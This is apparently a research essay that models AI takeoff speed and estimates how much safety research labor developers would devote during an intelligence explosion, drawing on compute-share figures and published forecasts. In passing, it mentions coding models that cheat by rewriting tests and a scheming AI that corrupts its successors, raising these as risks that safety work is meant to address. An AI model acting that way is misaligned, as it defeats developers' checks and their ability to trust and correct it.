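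Comparing *AI 2027* with what has happened since its publication gives a cruder estimate. In the scenario, the whole takeoff happens during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress up to early 2026 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. They later revised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

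In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration, five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. By then they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. A Superhuman AI Researcher would presumably have to come first, and none existed when they wrote, so their estimate implies at least the same chance that the step between these two milestones will take less than 14 months.

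Others have also shortened their forecasts. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected automated AI research to fit so much progress into a single year that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that shorter forecasts were right but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and worried that some people were overreacting.

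### Limits on experiments

The most serious objection to a short takeoff is that adding AI researchers doesn't add chips for their experiments. People improve algorithms largely by training models and seeing what works. If the workforce grows 900-fold, as in Forethought's starting definition, and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has 1/900 as much computing power for experiments.

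How much limited computing power would slow the takeoff depends on how well research labor can replace experiments. Forethought assumes that research input equals L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labor and C is computing power for experiments. If α were one half, 900 times the labor with the same computing power would give 30 times the input, and adding more labor would always help a little. But if each discovery takes a fixed number of experiments, however clever the researchers are, extra labor adds nothing once all the chips are in use, and the feedback loop stops. Forethought acknowledges that its assumption is important.

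AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that they would make progress only 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. From this answer and a few other assumptions, *AI 2027* estimated that a 900-fold increase in labor would speed up software progress about 21-fold. AI researchers could run smaller experiments and waste less computing power on bugs and unpromising ideas. In the AI Futures Model, better research taste raises the value of each experiment, so progress can accelerate even when growth in the number of experiments does not. Lifland also expects developers with vast amounts of labor to shift towards research that needs fewer chips.

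Small experiments may not reveal the best ideas, though. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss algorithms that only help at large scale. Their examples include the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each token. A huge AI workforce with tiny experiment budgets could test thousands of ideas and discard one as important as the transformer because it showed no advantage in a small model. AI companies hold much of the data that would settle this question.

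Tillman also doubts one estimate of how far algorithms could improve, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. If algorithms have less room to improve, the explosion would end sooner. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two sceptics whom Forethought cites, doubt that the explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. If they are right, most of the progress to superintelligence would depend on new chips, because a tenfold gain in effective compute is only about a year of progress at recent rates. Forethought expects algorithms to improve by at least several factors of ten.

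### Training time, data and the outside world

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, a developer has to train a new model to benefit from most new algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, list this among the possible bottlenecks. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) makes it central to the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time", and shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

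If a generation takes a month, only twelve fit in a year. Each can bring a larger gain than the last, so growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. Ord's result therefore rules out the most extreme takeoffs but not a short one, since twelve large improvements might be enough for superintelligence. A developer can also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Forethought's broad conclusions held when it tested a version of its simulation that included this.

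Data could be another limit. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guesses that modeling them separately would push back the predicted date of Automated Coder a bit, at least if AI-generated data are a poor substitute for real data. The problem may be worse for skills such as choosing a research direction, where it can take months to find out whether a decision was good. Kokotajlo replies that developers could make up for inefficient learning by pooling the experience of all their deployed agents. Kokotajlo also expects that research sped up by automation will produce new methods that learn from less data.

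Some sceptics expect AI to excel in the laboratory but not in the real world, where feedback is slow. Davidson thinks that neither this nor a shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both "AGI" (roughly, AI that can do almost everything people can) and "superintelligence" too vague to use as end points. Cotra would rather measure how many years of progress physical technologies such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year after AI automates the intellectual work. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect a very slow takeoff by that measure, even though they expect AGI soon.

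Slow change in the physical world would not necessarily give safety researchers more time. AI could become far better than people at research, persuasion and hacking while factories and laboratories stayed much the same. Researchers would gain time only if AI needed experience of the outside world to become superintelligent.

### How much the numbers can bear

All of these forecasts give precise figures based on guesses, and the forecasters admit it. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Forethought writes that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted". Kokotajlo considers the AI Futures Model the best available but trusts it less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will start.

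Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily improve its forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that complex models are more sensitive to their assumptions, and that the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters to METR's 8. Changing one parameter, which described how the length of tasks AI can complete would grow, could move the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August, the AI Futures Project began to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

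The project's own revisions support the objection. When it replaced the *AI 2027* models, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, more because of modeling changes than new evidence. The old timelines model had neglected diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. Less than a year later, the new model erred in the opposite direction by predicting progress that was too slow. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', it had assigned less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied for November 2026.

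The AI Futures Project defends such models on the grounds that they make reasoning explicit, so critics can see which guess they reject and replace it. A forecaster who just says "about a year" also relies on guesses about experiments, returns and limits, but nobody can check them. The models are therefore more useful for finding out which assumptions lead to a takeoff of months or of several years than for choosing a single length. Evidence may narrow the range for the early part of takeoff, since outsiders have begun to measure how much AI speeds up research. Nothing comparable can be measured yet for the later steps, where the 2025 interval reached a million human years.

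## How takeoff speed changes the amount of safety labor

Halving the length of a takeoff can halve the safety labor, remove nearly all of it, or even double it, depending on why the takeoff is faster. The labor halves if the workforce is the same size in both cases, but the workforce may differ. The takeoff may be faster because the developer has more AI researchers, because capability research is easier than expected, or because superintelligence is a smaller step from the AI that starts the takeoff.

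### The ratio of shares

Suppose a developer splits one AI workforce between capability and safety research in fixed proportions. The takeoff ends when the capability researchers have done enough work to reach superintelligence, and by then the safety researchers have done a fixed fraction of that amount:

safety labor = (safety share ÷ capability share) × capability labor needed to reach superintelligence

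If 5 percent of the workforce does safety research and 95 percent does capability research, each researcher-year of capability work comes with about 0.053 researcher-years of safety work. If superintelligence takes 1 million researcher-years of capability work, the developer also gets about 53,000 researcher-years of safety work. If it takes 100 million, the developer gets about 5.3 million. The amount of safety work depends only on the ratio of safety to capability work and the total capability work, so it is the same whether the period lasts a month or five years.

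The ratio of the safety share to the capability share is what counts, and it can differ even when the safety share is the same. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a developer normally puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research, 50 percent into capability research and 45 percent into serving customers. The ratio is then 0.1, almost twice as high as when 5 percent goes to safety research and 95 percent to capability research.

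The formula doesn't specify how much capability labor it would take to reach superintelligence. This depends partly on how many researchers work at once, because a larger workforce duplicates more work and so needs more researcher-years to make the same progress. A model of research growth can track both time and labor.

### A simple growth law

Economists have a standard equation for how research advances a technology. Ord applies it to intelligence explosions, as do Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* It can be written as

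growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, L is the capability workforce in human equivalents, and k is how easy the research is. The exponent λ is the return to adding researchers. If λ is 0.5, a workforce four times as large makes progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.42, a workforce of constant size progresses about 25 percent more slowly after each doubling of A. These two values give a return to research, r = λ ÷ β, of about 1.2, which roughly matches Forethought's median.

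On a fixed stock of chips, better software means a proportionally larger workforce, so L = cA, where c depends on how many chips run AI researchers. As in Forethought's simulation, gains in capability count as extra copies. Starting from A = 1 and ending at A₁, the length of the takeoff (T) and the total capability labor (W) are

T = 1/(k × c^λ) × (1 − A₁^(β−λ)) ÷ (λ − β)

W = c^(1−λ)/k × (A₁^(1+β−λ) − 1) ÷ (1 + β − λ)

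Time is proportional to 1/(k × c^λ), and labor is proportional to c^(1−λ)/k, so doubling k halves both. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling c halves the time but doubles the labor, because four times as many researchers work for half as long.

### Four ways to halve a takeoff

This example uses Forethought's starting workforce, equivalent to 0.9 million people, and its median estimate that software progress begins at eight times the recent pace. Software initially doubles in about 11 days. If superintelligence needs software 1,000 times better on this scale, the growth law gives a takeoff of about three months and 26 million researcher-years of capability work. If 5% of research labor goes to safety and 95% to capabilities, the takeoff also includes 1.4 million researcher-years of safety work. This is an illustration, not Forethought's forecast, because Forethought's simulation lets the returns to research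 fall as software approaches its limits.

Each of the following changes, made alone, cuts the takeoff from three months to a month and a half:

| Change | Capability labor (researcher-years) | Safety labor at 5 to 95 (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|
| None (three-month takeoff) | 26 million | 1.4 million |
| Four times as many chips run AI researchers | 52 million | 2.7 million |
| Research is twice as easy throughout | 13 million | 690,000 |
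| Ideas get harder to find more slowly (β is 0.16) | 6 million | 310,000 |
| Superintelligence needs software only 20 times better | 660,000 | 35,000 |

The four shorter takeoffs are equally long, but the one with the most safety labor has nearly 80 times as much as the one with the least. The last two changes reduce safety labor so much because they remove time when the workforce would be largest. If ideas stay easy to find, the developer saves most of its time late in the takeoff. If superintelligence is close, the takeoff ends before the workforce has grown much.

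A forecast of a short takeoff is therefore little help in estimating the amount of safety labor without the reason for the forecast. Someone who expects a faster takeoff because developers have bought more chips should usually expect more safety labor, while someone who expects it because better algorithms look easy to find should expect less. Less labor may be needed in the second case, though, if the same conditions also make alignment easier.

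The result for chips depends on λ. In the table, the extra chips only run researchers. If the developer also has four times as many chips for experiments, Forethought's median values imply that the takeoff becomes 56 percent shorter and total labor rises by 74 percent, a smaller gain than in the table.

If λ is above 1, more chips mean less total labor. Chan and colleagues average historical estimates for three subfields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Doubling the workforce would then more than double the pace of progress, and quadrupling c would cut the time to a seventh and total labor by 43 percent. Such a high λ is hard to believe for a workforce of millions, and Ord's version of the law rules it out because people working at the same time get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues also warn that the data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some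 gains that look like returns to research may have come from more chips.

At the other extreme, λ could be close to zero because experiments limit the pace of capability research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labor can readily replace computing power under its baseline model, but not under a model based on frontier experiments. If the second model is right, quadrupling the number of AI researchers would barely shorten the takeoff and would nearly quadruple the safety labor. Only safety research that needs few experiments could make full use of the extra labor.

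### Most of the labor comes at the end

In the three-month example, about 47 percent of the labor falls in the last doubling of software (A), which takes a week. The first six weeks contain only 2.5 percent. Each doubling of software doubles the workforce and takes almost as long as the previous one, so it provides about 1.9 times as much labor as the previous one. Over a long takeoff, the share of labor in the last doubling is close to 1 − 2^(−(1+β−λ)), which gives 47 percent for a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.42. With the averages from Chan and colleagues, the share would be about a third.

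Whenever λ exceeds β, the takeoff's length has a fixed limit, but the amount of labor it includes does not. Each doubling takes a little less time than the last, and in the example the total never passes about seven months, however much software improves. If superintelligence needed software a million times better instead of a thousand times, the takeoff would last about four and a half months instead of three, but it would include nearly 600 times as much labor. Misjudging how far away superintelligence is could therefore lead to a very large error in estimated labor, even if the error in estimated time is modest.

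If β exceeds λ, each doubling takes longer than the last, and even more of the labor comes late. With a λ of 0.5 and an r of 0.4 (the low end of Forethought's range), β is 1.25. The last doubling would contain about 70 percent of the labor but take about 40 percent of the period, so safety researchers would have much longer to use that labor.

Growth in computing power also concentrates safety labor late in the takeoff, even if software does not improve. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every six months during an 18-month takeoff, and a constant share of it goes to safety. The amounts of safety labor in the three half-years are then in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, so 57 percent of the total falls in the last six months. If software also improves, that percentage is higher.

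The total number of researcher-years therefore depends mostly on what the developer does at the end of the takeoff. In the three-month example, a developer that cut its safety share from 5 to 1 percent for the last doubling would lose about 38 percent of its total safety labor. A developer that put 25 percent into safety for the first six weeks and then returned to 5 percent would add less than 15 percent to the total, so the early effort hardly seems worth making if only the total counts.

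### Dangers that come before the labor

Early safety research can still be more valuable than the much larger amount done later, because research only helps against dangers that have not yet passed. A test for scheming developed in the last week of a takeoff cannot prevent what a scheming AI did in the first month. The AI that begins the takeoff is a particular concern, because if it is scheming and corrupts its successors, nobody should trust the huge AI workforce at the end with safety research. People and weaker AIs would have to do the research that could prevent this, before nearly all of the total labor becomes available.

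How much value safety labor loses by coming late depends on when the danger comes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff in which computing power doubles every six months. The scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75 percent chance of irreversible loss of control at full speed. In the last three months, AI moves through the upper half of the capability range, and three quarters of the danger occurs. If safety labor grew only with computing power, about two thirds of it would be done before those three months, in time to reduce most of the danger.

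The growth law is less favorable because nearly half of the labor happens in the last doubling. If a danger appeared halfway through the three-month takeoff, only 2.5 percent of the safety labor would have been done by then. The same total labor could therefore be ample for problems that appear only near superintelligence but almost useless for problems that appear with the first automated researchers.

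Gan concludes that a developer should spend more on safety early in the takeoff, relative to what it spends on customers, because early knowledge protects against more of the remaining danger. This conclusion assumes that what researchers learn from weaker models still applies to stronger ones. If it doesn't, late research has an advantage, because researchers can then study AIs that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

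### When the proportions break down

These totals all assume that safety and capability research use AI labor equally well. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a worse case, in which vast numbers of fast AIs advance capabilities while safety research still depends on slow humans. A field of 600 people would do 150 researcher-years of work in a three-month takeoff, compared with 1.4 million in the example. In that case, halving the length of the takeoff would halve the safety labor, whatever made the takeoff faster.

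A developer might also change the share of labor that goes to safety during the takeoff. It could move much of the workforce to safety after a worrying discovery, or away from safety if a competitor were close behind. Because so much of the labor comes late, a decision in the final weeks could affect the total amount of safety labor more than everything the developer had done until then.

Software progress may also stall before superintelligence, which could allow far more safety labor than a smooth takeoff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and amount of data. If software in the example stalled after improving a hundredfold and the developer had to wait for more chips, the capability workforce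 would by then equal 90 million people. With labor split 5 to 95 between safety and capabilities, each year of waiting would add about 4.7 million researcher-years of safety work, more than three times the total for the whole three-month takeoff.

The growth law is least reliable where it predicts the most labor. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems must be solved in sequence no matter how many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a separate parameter for how far research can be done in parallel. Ord expects each round of improvement to take some minimum time, which could turn accelerating growth into steady exponential growth. About half of the labor would then fall in the last doubling. The total would be larger than the growth law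 predicts, because the late doublings, when the workforce is huge, would take longer. But if safety research also had to be done in sequence, much of the additional labor would be of little use.

Some safety work takes calendar time no matter how many researchers are available. Chan and colleagues say the longest training runs take three months or more, so a safety experiment that needed one would take up the entire takeoff in the example. A takeoff that fast would require shorter training runs, which could also speed up some safety experiments, but not a study of how a model behaves after months of use.

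Calendar time matters much more in Gan's models than in the growth law. Learning in these models depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not on the amount, and half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power. That half might come from studying models already in use, for example. At the normal 5 percent share, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, so 18 months of research reduces the danger at the end of the takeoff by 79 percent. Nine months at the same rate would reduce it by only 54 percent, even if the takeoff were shorter because the developer had more chips and therefore more safety labor.

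## What share of the labor goes to safety

A developer can change its safety share overnight by giving its AI researchers different work. In the three-month example, raising the safety share from 5% to 10% and cutting the capabilities share from 95% to 90% would about double the safety labor. No AI workforce of that size exists yet, so the evidence comes from how developers now divide their computing power, staff and publications, and from whether they kept earlier promises.

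### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. The total excludes computing power for serving customers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Anthropic did not count work that makes models both safer and more capable as safety research. It also left out the computing power for safety classifiers, which are models that check whether other models are being used dangerously. Anthropic therefore considers the estimate conservative.

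The figure is also rough because, according to Gan, Anthropic relied on best-effort labels of what each job was for. It covers only one week, so a large training run that occupied many of the chips could have lowered safety's percentage even if the safety teams were doing as much as usual.

Anthropic had to reconstruct the split afterwards because it does not budget that way. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Gan quotes, the company describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" whose use it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". So the 6 percent was probably the sum of many separate decisions about which jobs to run, and it could change without anyone intending it to.

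The figure is lower as a share of all Anthropic's computing power. Gan calculates from the registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 73 percent for research, model development, internal use and free users. If research took between 60 and 73 percent, safety research took about 4 percent of the total.

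Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). If the July split held all quarter, safety research still used roughly $400 million of that, about as much as the company spent on all its computing in 2023.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes takes it to be the share of Anthropic's research computing power that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 takes it to be safety's share of AI-driven research. IT之家's reading would matter more here, because it would mean that safety's share of AI-driven research at Anthropic is already twice its share of the company's research overall. It would also mean the figure can't be used to compare Anthropic's AI-driven research with Dean's forecast. Neither reading is reliable enough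 to support much of a conclusion.

Gan cites estimates that research made up about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these estimates do not separate safety from capability research. Olson's rough headcount found that 3.4 percent of the staff at four leading companies worked full-time on safety. That total includes salespeople and lawyers, so the figure is not the share of researchers who work on safety.

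### Counting publications

Publications are easier to count than chips, but they are a weaker measure of effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The blogger used a language model to rate, from each title, how likely the work was to be about safety, then estimated how the safety share had changed over time at each company. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic.

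Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams have begun to publish more. The blogger thinks Google DeepMind's share reflects researchers' time better than the other two do, because a post on a company's front page differs from a paper in an index. The sample of 59 posts over about ten years is also small, and a short note counts as much as a project that took a large team a year.

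Experts have rated Anthropic more favorably. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a panel of researchers and governance specialists graded companies' safety practices, ranked Anthropic first in every domain and credited it with substantial investment in technical safety research. Both findings could be right, since Anthropic could invest more in safety than its rivals while its own safety share falls. But neither grades nor a count of blog posts is enough to calculate the share of labor that goes to safety.

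### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known promise about the safety share came in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI intended to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power, which is the plan that the labor estimates are meant to assess. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the four years.

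The words "to date" made the promise much smaller than it sounded. OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year, according to You. If its computing power grew at the same rate, the total would have been 27 times as large by mid-2026, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been only about 0.7 percent of that total. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, that would be well below the share Anthropic measured.

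OpenAI seems not to have given the team the 20 percent of computing power it promised. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported the same month that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI continued to do safety research in other teams, so we can't infer the company's total safety share from this episode. But it does show that a public percentage is worth little when it has no schedule and outsiders can't check it.

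### Proposed minimum shares

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that the world was investing heavily in making AI more powerful and far less in making it safe, and estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The proposed third is a share of spending rather than labor, and "ethical use" includes work that wouldn't help to align a superintelligence.

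In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that developers use at least 25 percent of their computing power for safety. According to Gan, this minimum applies to transparent safety research, and the proposals also include a minimum share for customers and limits on the models that developers may use for research. Together, the two minimums also restrict capability research by leaving less computing power for it.

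IFP, a think tank, proposes that experts decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A developer that passed one of these thresholds would get incentives to move resources out of the risky work, which it could put into either bringing existing AI to more users or making further automation safer. This avoids fixing a percentage for safety before anyone knows what the danger is, but the extra safety labor might arrive late, and some developers might put the resources into products instead.

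None of this is binding. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to submit to independent audits. Gan notes that the accord does not set an amount of computing power for safety research or specify which other use should be reduced to provide it.

The growth law shows what these percentages would mean if each were a share of AI research labor. The calculation holds the total workforce fixed at any given level of software, so every researcher added to safety comes from capability research.

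| Safety share of research labor | Safety labor (researcher-years) | Takeoff longer than at 5 percent by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent (Anthropic's measured share of computing power) | 1.7 million | 1 percent |
| 12 percent (twice that) | 3.4 million | 4 percent |
| 20 percent (OpenAI's pledge, as a share of current labor) | 6 million | 9 percent |
| 25 percent (AI Futures Project's floor) | 7.7 million | 13 percent |
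| One third (Bengio and colleagues) | 10.9 million | 19 percent |

Raising safety's share of the labor from 6 percent to a third multiplies safety labor more than sixfold and lengthens a three-month takeoff by a little over two weeks. The delay is small because, with a λ of 0.5, capability research slows by a smaller percentage than the percentage of researchers it loses.

The source of the added safety resources also matters. Suppose a developer starts from Gan's split (50 percent capability research, 5 percent safety, 45 percent customers) and raises the safety share to 15 percent. If the ten points come from the customers' share, safety research gets 0.3 units of resources for each unit that goes to capability research. If they come from capability research, it gets 0.375.

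### What counts as safety research

All these percentages depend on what counts as safety research, and much of the work at an AI company is a borderline case. A coding model that cheats by rewriting the tests it is supposed to pass is slightly misaligned, and it is also a bad product. Stopping it from cheating helps safety, but the company would have paid for that work even without any concern about superintelligence. The same is true of training a model to follow instructions or to refuse requests that would embarrass its maker.

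Safety work can also speed up capability research. Interpretability researchers who find out why a model fails at a task may show their colleagues how to fix the failure, and better methods for supervising AIs that do research let a developer use more of those AIs. In some of Gan's simulations, a unit of computing power in safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit in capability research. Gan finds that a regulator who had to set a fixed rule would gain more from knowing whether this spillover exists than from knowing whether safety research is productive. Spillover changes how long a given rule delays AI, and therefore how much safety research the regulator can reasonably require.

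In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose counting any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Companies would log every job that runs on their chips, and a mixture of AI and human reviewers would classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen admit that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact definition matters little so long as a company can't improve capabilities much through work classified as something else.

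This suits their purpose of verifying a slowdown, but not an estimate of safety labor. Some of the most useful safety research may have side effects on capabilities, and the rule would exclude it. The rule would also count projects that neither affect capabilities nor make AI safer.

The safety share can double depending on which work is counted as safety. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company disclosure in which 64 percent of computing power goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers. The safety share is 4 percent if only the other research counts, and 8 percent if the classifiers count too. Running classifiers makes AI safer to use today, but it adds little to what anyone knows about aligning a stronger AI.

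A developer in Anthropic's position could also double the 6 percent of its research computing power that goes to safety by reclassifying existing work. An unknown amount of the other 94 percent goes to work that serves both safety and capabilities. Counting about one sixteenth of that 94 percent as safety would raise the safety share to 12 percent, and counting 15 percent of it would raise the share to 20 percent. Depending on how much mixed work there is, a company might meet a legal minimum this way without deceiving anyone.

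Dean and Larsen expect this kind of pressure and warn that companies can misclassify work without deliberately lying. They propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects not counted as capability research, chosen at random and weighted by computing power, so that outsiders could judge whether the labels were fair. With further measures, they think, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to mislead them. That would be accurate enough to detect a large cut in capability research. But if the figure means 6 percent of all computing power, the error is larger than the whole safety share in their example.

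An estimate of safety researcher-years should count only work that would help with the AI systems a takeoff produces. The 6 percent figure may be too low because it leaves out mixed work, or too high because some of the work it includes concerns only current products. Nobody has published a breakdown showing which error is larger.

### Computing power is not labor

Knowing safety's exact share of computing power isn't enough to work out its share of the labor, because most research computing power may go to training runs and experiments. Suppose a developer uses 80 percent of its research computing power for training and experiments and 20 percent to run AI researchers. If safety research gets 2.5 percent of the power used for training and experiments and 20 percent of the power used for AI researchers, its overall share is 6 percent. If it gets 7 percent and 2 percent instead, its overall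 share is still 6 percent, but it has only a tenth as much labor.

The higher figure seems more likely. According to IT之家, Anthropic says safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so the percentage doesn't represent its overall safety effort. If safety projects use less computing power per researcher than capability projects do, safety's share of researchers must be higher than its share of computing power.

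The share of staff who work on safety will become a worse measure of how much labor goes to safety as AI takes over more of the work. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on a sample of about 15,000 pieces of work from its July records, and had Claude investigate how much of each piece AI had done. Claude did not act fully on its own in any of the work measured. While people still direct nearly everything, the number of safety staff limits how many AIs a company can use well for safety research. Once AI directs the work, a company with a small safety staff could assign a large part of its AI workforce to safety, or almost none of it.

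### Whether developers will raise the share

The economic argument that developers will raise the share of labor going to safety depends on a shortage of chips for experiments. When that shortage holds back capability research, a developer loses little by moving AI researchers to safety work that needs mostly thought. If a third of the labor goes to safety, the delay in the growth law is 19 percent when λ is 0.5 but about 7 percent when λ is 0.2. At the lower value, even a developer that cared mainly about winning might accept the delay in exchange for a great deal of safety research.

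Self-interest also gives developers a reason to do more safety research as AI gets stronger. A company that can't trust its AI researchers can't safely let them improve its models. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* calls OpenAI's rising share of safety publications rational for a company whose models are becoming more powerful. Gan notes that Anthropic says it has delayed releases and limited the first users of some models so that safety measures could keep up. It accepted these setbacks without a law fixing the share of its labor that goes to safety.

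But competition pushes safety's share of the labor down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as a plan to have AI improve AI and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On his reading, Anthropic would pace its progress only if the whole industry did. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, as one might expect in a document for investors, so it may be a poor guide to what the company would do in an emergency. Still, the financial pressure is clear. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Gan reports that customers have wanted more computing power than the company could supply. Chips that run automated safety researchers could instead be used to earn money or improve the next model.

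A two-week delay harms a developer with a six-month lead much less than one with a ten-day lead. Delay also does the most harm at the end of the takeoff, when a rival might overtake. Developers may well run generous safety programs early on, when doing so sets them back little, and cut them in the final weeks, which matter most for the total amount of safety research.

So the two arguments apply to different resources. Developers will find thinking labor easiest to give to safety, and safety's share of it could rise well above 6 percent without any agreement. Large safety experiments compete directly with capability research for chips, and OpenAI's team reportedly could not get the chips it needed despite a public promise. The estimate with 100,000 safety agents assumes 5 percent, which is close to what Anthropic measured for computing power and may be too low for labor. Keeping safety's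 share at a quarter or a third throughout the takeoff, including its last weeks, would probably require a rule that also binds competitors. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on pacing.

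## One explicit estimate, step by step

The example of 100,000 safety agents at 40 times human speed comes from the fullest public estimate of how much safety research a takeoff could contain. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote it in a LessWrong comment in September 2025. *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) had defended the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Greenblatt replied that current techniques would be out of date by the time superintelligence was built, because vast numbers of AIs would already have worked on alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it very unlikely that developers could get so much work out of AIs without first slowing down a lot. Greenblatt admitted that he had never properly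 analyzed the question, and the estimate was his quick attempt to do so.

He assumes that a company spends 5 percent of its resources on reducing the risk of an AI takeover, not counting work with an obvious commercial payoff, such as stopping models from gaming their training tasks. He also assumes that the company only ever slows down briefly. He then considers the periods before and after handover separately. An AI fit for handover must be able to do all safety work, so it is more capable than one that only automates AI research, though perhaps less capable than top-expert-dominating AI. Before handover, people with AI help have to make this AI trustworthy. Afterwards, it has to keep its successors aligned while the other 95 percent of resources go into making them more capable.

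### Before handover

Greenblatt supposes that the AI fit for handover arrives in late 2030, five years after he wrote. For the first three years, AI hardly speeds up safety research. In the fourth year the field moves 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI, mostly because engineering and experiments take less time, and in the fifth year it moves 4 times as fast:

3 × 1 + 1 × 2.5 + 1 × 4 = 9.5 years of progress

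If the technical field stayed at about 600 people, it would do 5,700 researcher-years of work in 9.5 years. The agents in the second half of the estimate do 2 million researcher-years. So nearly all the labor comes after handover, but nobody can rely on it unless the earlier human work has gone well.

The estimate's dates may be too late, since several forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If an AI fit for handover then arrived by the end of that year, the three slow years would shrink to about three months, and the total would fall below 7 years of progress. It would fall further if the two faster years also became shorter.

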